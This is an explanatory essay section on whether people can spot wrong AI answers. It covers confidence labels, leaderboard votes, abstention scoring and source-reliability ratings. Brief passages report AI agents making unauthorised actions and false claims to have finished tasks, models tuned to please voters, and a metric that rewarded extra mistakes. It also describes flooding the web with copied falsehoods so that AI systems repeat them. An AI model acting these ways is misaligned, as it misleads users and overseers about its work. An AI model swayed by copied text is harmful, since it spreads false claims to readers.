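Readers could catch errors by checking only the answers that look wrong, if wrong answers looked different from right ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell them apart. The researchers showed 122 Americans answers from three AI models, each with the model's default explanation. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and others saw trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct.

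People overestimated the models' accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, their estimates missed the actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. Part of that gap comes from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the three models got only 50% to 63% right, so participants who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high.

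The researchers also measured how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones. They took every pair of one right and one wrong answer that a participant had rated, and calculated how often the right answer had the higher rating. Guessing would give 50% and perfect judgment 100%. Participants scored 59% or 60%, depending on the model. The models' internal confidence, meaning the probability that each model assigned to its answer, scored between 75% and 78% on the same measure. This internal confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that readers didn't get from the models' explanations.

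A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right from wrong, so a system can gain trust by writing more without becoming more accurate. With long explanations, people rated the right answer above the wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they saw no explanation, a difference that could be chance.

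All three models are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but that doesn't show whether people can spot the remaining mistakes more easily. Steyvers and colleagues also tested only short factual questions, and told the trivia group not to look anything up. The scores measure how well people can judge answers from the text alone, as readers do when they don't check.

### The visible error rate

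The detection rate, the share of wrong answers that readers notice are wrong, determines what a developer or a rating site can learn from complaints. Someone outside sees only the errors that readers both notice and report:

visible error rate = error rate × detection rate × reporting rate

A hypothetical example shows how complaint counts can mislead even if readers report every error they notice. System A is wrong 10% of the time and readers notice half of its errors, so they flag 5% of its answers. System B is wrong 20% of the time, but its errors are harder to see and readers notice only a fifth of them, so they flag 4% of its answers. A ranking by complaints would put B first, although it makes twice as many mistakes. B also leaves readers with more false beliefs, since 16 of every 100 answers it gives are wrong without anyone noticing, compared with 5 from A.

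More readers wouldn't fix this, because even a million reports would only make the 5% and 4% figures more precise, and B would still rank above A. If readers report the errors they notice equally often for both systems, the worse system looks better whenever its lower detection rate more than offsets its higher error rate. B makes twice as many errors as A, so it looks better if its detection rate is less than half of A's.

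Comparisons of one system over time have the same weakness. If an update to system A cut its error rate from 10% to 8% but also made its answers more polished, readers might notice only 30% of the errors instead of 50%. Complaints would then fall from 5% of answers to 2.4%, and the developer could announce that it had halved the problem, even though the share of answers that mislead readers had risen from 5% to 5.6%. The detection rate can fall without anyone intending it, and some evidence suggests that training a model on human approval lowers it.

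The formula leaves out correct answers that readers wrongly report. The results of Steyvers and colleagues give a rough idea of how many there might be. If people's ratings of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to produce the 59% score, a reader who doubts the least convincing tenth of right answers would catch only about 17% of wrong ones. For a system that is wrong 10% of the time, this reader would flag 17 of the 100 errors in 1,000 answers, along with 90 of the 900 correct answers. More than four in five of these reports would be about correct answers, and a developer who acted on them without checking could make the system worse.

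Nobody can estimate the true error rate from complaints without knowing what share of errors readers notice, which can't be determined from complaints alone. Someone has to establish independently which answers were wrong, for instance by auditing a random sample or planting known errors to see how many of them readers catch.

### Would regular users or experts notice?

Using a chatbot every day teaches people about its weaknesses only if they can notice its mistakes. Suppose a user expects system B to be right 70% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time. As in the earlier examples of Bayes' rule, they give that expectation the weight of ten answers. They count every answer as right unless they notice a mistake. After 100 answers, they have counted 96 as right and 4 as wrong, so they now expect about 94% accuracy. After 1,000 answers, they expect 96%, and new evidence changes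 their estimate much less. The user has followed the updating formula correctly, but has become more certain of a less accurate estimate because they counted unnoticed mistakes as right answers.

The experiments give this some support, but only over short periods. Across the first four conversations of Experiment 2, Jones and colleagues found no systematic change in how often students followed their advisers, whatever the adviser's record. Months of use might be different, because a regular user sometimes asks about things they know well, catches the AI contradicting itself, or hears from a colleague that an answer was wrong. Each of these gives the user a little feedback, which a five-conversation experiment mostly rules out.

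In both sets of experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable did no better, even though experts know more of the right answers. Steyvers and colleagues split the participants who saw GPT-3.5's answers by whether they expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right. The more confident group ranked right answers above wrong ones 60% of the time and the others 58%, with no evidence of a real difference. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more of those questions correctly at the start, but the AI persuaded them just as easily. People who said they enjoy thinking hard were slightly more resistant, by about four percentage points for a typical difference between people in this trait.

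This is weak evidence about real experts. Most participants were students or online volunteers who rated their own expertise, and only 3% of the ratings in the persuasion experiments were "advanced". A physics student who has taken two courses has much less expertise than a radiologist looking at a scan or a programmer reviewing code in a language she has used for ten years. To measure how much professional expertise protects people, researchers would have to plant errors in the kind of work professionals do and count how many they miss. The journalists who graded the European broadcasters' test found serious errors, but they were looking for them, and their count doesn't show how many they missed.

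There is better evidence that knowing the particular answer helps. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they estimated that the AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer they held with 50% confidence, and still 60% out of one they held with 90% confidence. Confidence made much less difference when the person was wrong and the AI argued for the truth, so confident people weren't simply stubborn. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave to these tricky questions with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

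Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise may help people when quality is hard to judge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may be more careful about recommending an operation to someone who can tell whether it is necessary, but doctors may also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery.

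Experts are also better at spotting errors only within their own field. A tax lawyer who can catch a chatbot's mistakes about tax may carry her trust in it over to immigration law, where she is no better than a layperson at noticing its errors.

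## Do confidence labels and accuracy scores help readers trust AI answers correctly?

Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could. One possible remedy is to show readers that confidence, for example by printing "85% confident" under an answer or colouring the phrases most likely to be wrong. Developers and testing companies also publish scores for whole systems, such as the share of test questions a system answered correctly or its rank on a leaderboard.

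With a low-confidence label on the ballot deadline, the Pennsylvania voter would have known to doubt that answer. If he had instead learned that the chatbot gets 95% of test questions right, he would probably have felt reassured.

### What a score for one answer can claim

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, describe three common ways to estimate whether AI text is factual. One is to use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, which tend to be higher in factual sentences. Another is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. The third is to compare each claim with outside sources. All three can go wrong. For example, a chatbot that gives the same wrong deadline nine times out of ten would get a high score for agreement, and a comparison with outside sources will repeat any mistakes in them.

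Nobody can check a confidence percentage against a single answer, either. An "85% confident" label is accurate if about 85% of the answers with that label are right, so about one in seven will be wrong even if the label is perfectly calibrated. Calibration alone also doesn't make a label useful. If a system that is right 85% of the time put "85%" under everything it wrote, the labels would be accurate but wouldn't help readers decide which answers to doubt.

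### High and low confidence

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 5,151 US adults who use AI chatbots at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The errors were watering the plant every day, multiplying instead of dividing, and starting the drug at five times the right dose. The researchers also varied what came with the answer: nothing, a "high" or "low" confidence label, a more prominent bubble with the same message, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons plus confident or hesitant wording.

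Participants first rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing whether it was right. Among those who saw some statement of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence statement therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither affected them much. High confidence raised ratings for both right and wrong answers, and the size of the increase did not differ significantly between them.

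The researchers assigned the labels without regard to correctness, so participants could not benefit from them. In a real product, high confidence should appear more often on right answers, so the same small effect would help readers. Perfect labels would widen the gap between readers' ratings of right and wrong answers from about 0.15 to 0.30 points. If "high" appeared on 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the gap would grow by less than 0.05 points. These estimates assume that people react to informative labels as they did to uninformative ones. With enough feedback, they might learn to rely more on the labels, as people did with stated confidence in Li and Steyvers's experiment.

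When participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. This doesn't really count against labels, since readers don't need one once they know whether the answer is right. But most chatbot users never find out, and they act on their first impression.

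Trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, perhaps partly because the high confidence had raised trust in the first place. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers might prefer cautious labels, because people see following bad advice as worse than ignoring good advice. But labels that are too cautious lower trust in correct answers.

People also disagree about what "confidence" means. The researchers had earlier interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, who all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. Some understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share based on the cited source. One said that if the system was very confident, it must have checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. For an answer containing 20 claims, "85%" could mean a 15% chance of a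 mistake, three false claims, or no need to check it. Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

In a survey of 1,000 US users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common ways people checked answers, far less common than looking things up elsewhere. In the experiment, participants were more sceptical about the drug dose than about the other topics, regardless of which indicator they saw.

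Four of the experiment's six researchers did this work at Meta, which has its own chatbot, although the results don't obviously favour the company. The experiment probably understates what labels can do, because participants judged a single screenshot and had no decision to make. Research that measured decisions found larger effects. Do and Geyer cite an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance and improved people's judgments.

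### Marking or hiding the doubtful parts

A long answer can be mostly right but contain one dangerous error, and a single percentage doesn't show where it is. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested colour-coding parts of an answer with 208 employees of IBM, where the researchers also worked. In the first of two experiments, participants read an answer about Beyoncé's film roles, roughly half of it wrong, next to a source text they could assume was correct. They then saw the same answer in six marked-up versions, most of which coloured words or phrases from red (probably false) to green (probably true).

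Trust in the AI system rose from 2.63 out of 7 for the plain answer to between 3.21 and 3.62 for the marked versions. In the second experiment, with one medical and one human resources question, it rose from 2.75 to as much as 3.67. The wording of the answers hadn't changed, so people trusted the system more even though it made the same mistakes. That could be reasonable if they were judging the answer and its markings together, since a system that reliably flags its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't.

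But the experiments can't show whether the rise was justified. Every answer was partly wrong, so there was no fully correct one to compare it with, and participants never had to accept or reject a claim. The researchers also planted the errors and based the scores on them, so the colours were far more reliable than any real detector's would be.

Do and colleagues point to an exploratory result as a sign of calibration. Trust fell among participants who had first rated the plain answer as accurate and rose among those who had noticed its problems. However, only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the plain answer highly, and people selected for an unusually high first rating tend to give a lower one next time anyway. Colouring every phrase significantly improved ratings for ease of checking in the first experiment but not in the second, where adding a numerical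 score to every term made those ratings much worse.

Do and Geyer tried hiding the doubtful material instead. They showed 148 IBM employees biographies written by ChatGPT in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions, which treated the errors differently. The vague version, for example, replaced "moving to Paris in 1950" with "moving to another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants decided whether one statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia link to check.

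| Version of the biography | Trust in the AI (1–5) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Readers trusted the text significantly more when the doubtful parts were removed, and this time the text was more accurate. This is the clearest case of trust following accuracy in the two IBM studies. The evidence on decisions is weaker. Removing the doubtful parts or making them vague led to better decisions than highlighting them, but neither did significantly better than leaving the biography unchanged. The test also favored hiding the doubtful parts, because its false statements came from the original biographies. People who read an edited version had never seen the false claim, which made it easier to reject.

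Human annotators had identified the errors in advance. An automatic detector would miss some errors and remove some true facts. If a biography contains 19 true facts and 15 false ones, and a detector removes ten of the false facts and three of the true ones, the biography's accuracy rises from 56% to 76%. But five errors remain, and a reader who knows that the doubtful parts were removed may be less inclined to look for the remaining errors.

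Highlighting has the same problem, because an error the detector misses looks as safe as a correct statement. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. None of these studies shows a label raising trust in correct answers while leaving trust in wrong ones unchanged.

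### How many answers an accuracy score needs

Scores for whole systems avoid some of these difficulties, because testers can grade many answers against known facts. The number they need is larger than most readers would guess. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and another 95%. By the usual statistical standards, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally accurate systems, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of graded answers required from each system is roughly

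n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% standards. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference the test has to detect. Asking both systems the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

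One such comparison is feasible, but a chatbot's accuracy differs between topics, so a reader with a question about ballots needs the accuracy score for voting. Covering 20 topics would take about 8,600 graded answers per system, and testers would have to repeat the work after every update that might change the results. Comparisons also get harder as systems improve. Telling 98% accuracy from 99% takes about 2,300 graded answers per system, even though the second system makes half as many mistakes.

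In the European broadcasters' test, 271 journalists graded about 675 answers per assistant, roughly enough to detect the six-point gap found between Gemini and ChatGPT on serious factual failures. There were fewer than 25 answers per assistant on each question, far too few to compare assistants on one subject. A private user who asked a chatbot five questions a day about one topic, and somehow learned whether each answer was correct, would need almost three months to collect 430 results.

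Designers may use a general score where they need a specific one because they have nothing better. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions that estimates both its own trustworthiness and the user's trust in it, and intervenes when the two diverge. The trustworthiness estimate starts from a general benchmark, a standard set of test questions, which the researchers acknowledge is a departure from what their design required. An observer then adjusts the estimate by hand for events during the session. The researchers also acknowledge that these adjustments are judgments and don't measure the quality of the answers. If the estimate is too high, a warning meant to correct the user's trust could lead them to rely on the system too much.

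### Leaderboards built on votes

The best-known ranking of chatbots doesn't measure accuracy at all. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, picks the one they found more helpful. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from their wins and losses. On the usual scale,

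chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that a model should win 64% of its contests, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

Each of these votes records approval, so a model loses votes for an error only if voters notice it. Suppose model A is wrong 10% of the time and model B 20% of the time, and voters otherwise like them equally. If voters noticed every error and always chose the correct answer when only one was wrong, A would win 55% of contests and lead by about 35 points. If they noticed only a fifth of the errors, A would win 51% and lead by 7 points. A slightly more attractive writing style could then cancel out the advantage of making half as many mistakes.

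Developers can also influence their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model before publishing the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Picking the highest score tends to overstate a model's quality because scores depend partly on chance. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average.

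Arena replied that the advantage is much smaller, around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. It also objected that a larger estimate in the study came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of random variation. New votes do remove the effect of luck, but if the versions really differ, private testing also helps a company find the one that voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help people find the best model, but whether it is a benefit depends on what voters can judge. Even an 11-point boost is larger than the 7 points system A earned in the example above by making half as many mistakes.

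A model's leaderboard entry can differ from the version released to the public, as happened with Llama 4. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

The companies that take part most also receive the most data on what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 questions and that an AI model, not a person, judges the answers. The result is therefore poor evidence of how many points a company could gain on the live leaderboard.

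Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and Arena was defending that ranking. They disagree less than it seems about the share of votes that went to open models. Arena objected that the share was 40.9%, not 8.8%, but the study gives separate figures of 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, which add up to 38.6%.

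Outsiders can manipulate the votes as well. Arena hides the models' names, but a voter who recognises a model from its style, or gets it to reveal its name, can favour it every time. For a model with 3,000 votes and evenly matched opponents, about 100 extra votes in its favour would raise its score by 11 points. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and in January 2026 it began to filter more consistently for conversations that reveal a model's identity. Someone who voted honestly most of the time would be harder to catch.

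Arena has adopted some of the recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. According to its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena now publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that it silently removed 205 models and officially listed only 47. If a developer tested a model before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But developers may still test several unreleased versions, see the scores privately and withdraw any version. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions.

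More votes and better filters can make the ranking a fairer measure of what people like. For instance, in May 2026 Arena began correcting one group of votes for a bias towards the answer on the left. It can't correct this way for errors that voters don't notice, because the votes contain no sign of them.

Newer Arena rankings rely less on preference. One launched in June 2026 scores AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, on signals such as whether users download the files or ask for another attempt. Another, from October, measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Such signals can also mislead. Until September 2026, one of the scores gave models credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena now evaluates every turn it can judge.

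### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Factuality benchmarks, by contrast, check each answer against a known correct one. Their results still depend on how they score questions a system declines to answer. This invented example compares two systems on 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right, of all questions | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
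| System that abstains when unsure | 62 | 3 | 35 | 62% | 95% |

A benchmark that counts only right answers would rank the guessing system first. But the cautious system is much safer for a reader who can't spot errors, because it gives a tenth as many wrong answers. If a benchmark added one point for each right answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, the cautious system would score 59 and the guessing system 40.

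The penalty for a wrong answer determines when guessing is worthwhile. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises a system's average score only when its chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). With no penalty, every guess is worth making. A penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of nine points sets it at 90%. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is greater for a drug dose than for a film quiz.

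Readers need to know both how often a system answers and how often those answers are right, because a system could reach 100% accuracy by answering one easy question and refusing the rest. In Gardner's voting study, for instance, a count of wrong answers alone would have left out the many refusals and blank replies.

Having people vote between two answers doesn't protect abstention in the same way. Someone who doesn't know the ballot deadline might well choose a wrong date over a suggestion to ask the county election office.

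## Can ratings of sources make AI answers more reliable?

AI search summaries and many chatbot answers draw on web pages that the system looks up first, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose such a system searches for the Pennsylvania ballot deadline and finds the right date on a county website but the wrong one on three small news sites. A confidence label might warn the reader that the answer is doubtful, but a source-reliability score, which rates how accurate a publisher has been, could help the system choose the right date before it answers.

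### Who rates sources, and how

NewsGuard employs journalists to rate news websites on nine pass-or-fail criteria worth 100 points in total, according to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*. A site earns 22 points if it doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 each for correcting errors and for separating news from opinion, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The other 25 points are for openness about owners, advertising, editors and authors. NewsGuard calls any site that scores below 60 unreliable.

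NewsGuard's score counts practices such as disclosing ownership as well as accuracy, so it isn't the probability that a statement on a site is true. A site that failed only the first two criteria, by publishing falsehoods and reporting irresponsibly, would score 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". An accurate site would score 57.5 and count as unreliable if it published no corrections, mixed news with opinion, and didn't disclose its owners, editors or authors. Few real sites may resemble either of these, but an AI developer who read the scores as accuracy rates would wrongly rank the first site as more accurate.

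Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. The ratings run from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated", for sources that editors should almost never cite, and a blacklist. Editors settle each rating by open discussion and archive the arguments. They can rate one publisher differently by subject or period. By 2024 they considered Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science but not on other subjects, and they give the technology site CNET a lower rating for the period starting in November 2022, when it was publishing error-filled articles written by AI. These separate ratings help readers match their trust to a source's reliability better than a single score does, but the process takes a lot of work. One debate, about the Anti-Defamation League, involved 120 editors and lasted two months.

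Ordinary readers can also rate sources. In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in which about 2,000 Americans rated their trust in 60 outlets, some mainstream, some hyperpartisan and some that published invented stories. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with those of professional fact-checkers (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Rand told MIT Sloan that this was because neither group trusted the fake or hyperpartisan sites. A high correlation is easier to get when the outlets differ so much, and MIT News notes that crowds would probably be less useful for identifying the very best sources.

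Facebook had planned to count only the ratings of people who already knew an outlet, which Rand called "a terrible idea" because the crowd did much worse that way. People probably distrust sites they have never heard of, and most fake news sites are obscure. But that distrust would also penalise a good new local paper. It is also unclear how well crowd ratings would withstand organised manipulation, according to research quoted by Nieman Lab. Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) proposed using the political diversity of a site's visitors as a signal, which doesn't require any ratings.

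Algorithms can also infer reliability from agreement between sources, a method called truth discovery. The algorithm first weights all sources equally and takes the most common answer to each question as true. It then scores each source by how often it gave those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on higher-scoring sources, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. For example, if sites A, B and C list election deadlines for ten counties, and A and B agree on all ten while C differs on five, C gets a low score. When only B and C list an eleventh county and give different dates, the algorithm uses B's date.

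In 2015, Google researchers published a method for rating sources called Knowledge-Based Trust. It used 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages, and it tried to separate mistakes on a page from mistakes made by the software that read it. Any method that relies on agreement between sources has trouble with copying, though, because if one source copied a claim from another, their agreement is not evidence that the claim is right.

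### How far the ratings agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's. Correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so experts broadly agreed on which sites were better than others, but they agreed less on individual scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left-wing site Common Dreams got 0.75 from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers. The conservative network Newsmax got 0.50 and 0.14 from the same two raters.

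Cut-offs don't transfer between sets of ratings either. A developer who excluded every site rated below 0.60 would exclude 80% of the sites the fact-checkers covered, but only 29% of those covered by another company, Ad Fontes Media. Much of this difference may come from which sites each rater chose to cover. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that a site's articles are rarely, if ever, equally good. For example, low-rated sites often republish accurate reports from news agencies.

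Combining several ratings removes the quirks of each rater but not a bias they all share. It can also count the same opinion twice. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* merges lists from several raters. The largest list covers 11,519 sites, one fewer than the combined list that Lin and colleagues published. If it is the same list, any rater in it that Science Feedback also includes separately is counted twice.

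### Weighing sources that disagree

Suppose a system knew how often each source was right on a certain kind of yes-or-no question. Bayes' rule would then tell it how much each source's answer should count. A source that is right with probability p says "yes" with probability p when the answer is yes and 1 − p when it is no. Its "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of yes by p / (1 − p). With logarithms, this multiplication becomes addition, so each source gets a vote with the weight

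weight = log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, a source that is right 50% of the time has a weight of 0, one that is right 60% of the time has 0.41, and one that is right 90% of the time has 2.20. If "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and one 90% source says no while three 60% sources say yes, the weights total 2.20 for "no" and 1.22 for "yes." A simple majority vote would choose "yes," but the weighted vote favors "no" by 0.98, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that the answer is no.

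The calculation assumes that the sources make mistakes independently, so ten websites that carry the same article should count as one source.

| Says "no" | Says "yes" | Chance that the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| One 90% source | Three independent 60% sources | 27% |
| One 90% source | Ten copies of one 60% outlet, counted once | 14% |
| One 90% source | The same ten copies, counted as ten sources | 86.5% |

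Six copies would be enough to outweigh the better source. This makes it worthwhile to flood the web with text for AI systems to read. The pro-Russian Pravda network, for example, republishes the same stories on well over a hundred websites. Few people read these sites, and some researchers suspect they are meant mainly for AI systems.

Reliability scores alone don't stop someone from flooding a system with copies of a false claim, because a new website has no track record. If the system assumed that unknown sites were right just 51% of the time, 55 copies would outweigh a source that is right 90% of the time. If it assumed 50%, the copies would have no effect, but neither would honest new sites. It is better to detect the copies. Two accurate sites will agree anyway, so shared right answers are weak evidence of copying, but two sites with the same unusual mistake probably have a common origin.

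### What language models do when sources conflict

A developer could program these weights into a system, but in many systems the language model reads the conflicting pages and writes an answer without them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 downloadable models from four families handle such conflicts. The researchers wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products, so the models couldn't already know the answer. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how much a model's preference between the two versions changed when the tables carried the names of invented sources.

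Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over individual people and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Repeating a claim reversed the preference for government sources. When a government agency gave one answer and a table from a single social media user, shown twice, gave another, all 13 models favoured the user. The repetition moved their preferences by an average of 30 percentage points.

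In another version, two different users backed the claim, but their names appeared together above a single table. This moved preferences by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government agency. The models gave more weight to a second copy from the same person than to support from a second person, when they should have done the opposite.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition, which helped but usually wasn't enough. They then trained one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 78% when the sources were the government agency and a social media user. The copies in these tests were identical, so a program could have deleted the duplicates. Real copies are often reworded, and nobody knows yet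 whether the training would work on those. The models were also small or old by current standards, and had to pick an answer without reasoning through the problem.

Models can also mistake work that only looks careful for careful work. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the other three and described how it had reached its number. In some versions, it also reported statistics that couldn't be true, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a share of 75%, the correct interval would be about 3.5 points wide.

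When a model had only this claim to review, it identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, although all the models also criticised every valid claim. In the four-way chat, they mostly accepted the interval. Across the three topics in the experiment, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. On one topic, the models usually missed the flaw even when they reviewed the claim alone, so ignorance explains part of that figure, but not all of it. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the source significant weight.

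Pradhan and Goley, who work at Amazon, conclude that telling models to check statistics makes them sceptical of good and bad evidence alike, but their results support this for only five of the six models they tested. They measured a dissenting source's influence on a scale from 0 (the model follows the other sources) to 1 (it follows the dissenter). When they told Claude Opus 4.5 to check the numbers, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. The other five models reacted about equally to both. All six have newer successors, which may do better.

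These experiments show that source cues affect answers, but developers also need to know whether using the cues makes answers more accurate. In a preliminary test, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model judge the trustworthiness of the documents it had retrieved before it rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. If the score is the percentage of correct answers, the extra step fixed about one answer in 600. The model made its own judgments, so professional ratings such as NewsGuard's might help more. Some AI companies are NewsGuard customers, but none of these three studies gave a model NewsGuard's ratings.

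### Do ratings change what people read?

Researchers have tested professional ratings on human readers. In a field experiment published in 2022, Aslett and colleagues randomly encouraged some Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a rating next to links in search results and social media feeds. After three weeks, they found no average change in how much low-quality news people read, and the labels didn't make people noticeably better at judging popular false claims. Those who had been reading the most misinformation showed signs of improvement, but the researchers considered this evidence only suggestive.

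*Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* found that most visits to unreliable sites from search engines came from people looking for those specific sites, who would learn little from a warning label. Labels were more effective in a simulated social network, where *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* found that information about source credibility helped participants tell true posts from false ones and reduced their engagement with misinformation. One possible reason is that participants didn't want to damage their reputation by sharing something false, a concern that wouldn't apply to someone reading a chatbot's answer alone.

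Ratings could have a strong effect on AI answers even though their effect on readers is weak. A browser label works only if the reader notices the rating and decides to go elsewhere. An AI system chooses the pages for the reader, and its developer could exclude low-rated sites for every user. Mistakes in the ratings would then affect every user too, and most would never know that a rating had influenced the answer.

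### Track records for public figures

The weighting formula requires knowing how often a source is right on a particular kind of question, which ratings of whole websites don't provide. *Design Sketches* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a method that comes closer to providing this. An AI system would collect a public figure's past statements, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events, and the promises against what the person did. A browser tool would display the resulting track record, which might show that someone is reliable on one topic but regularly overpromises on another.

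Forethought considers a tool that scores people on their statements more or less feasible with the AI of late 2025, but lists several difficulties. Many statements are too vague to score, so Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible interpretations. People could improve their scores by saying only safe, boring things or by deleting claims that turned out badly, so the tool would also have to track who says interesting things and who deletes claims. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

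Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources count as the standard of truth on controversial questions. That would make the tool more acceptable but less useful, because a user who trusted only Newsmax and one who trusted only the New York Times could see opposite track records for the same senator, and each would have their existing opinion confirmed.

Splitting a record by topic also leaves few claims on each topic, as it does when chatbots' accuracy is scored by topic. A politician with 200 checkable claims on 20 topics would have about ten per topic, so a 20-point difference between two topics could easily be luck.

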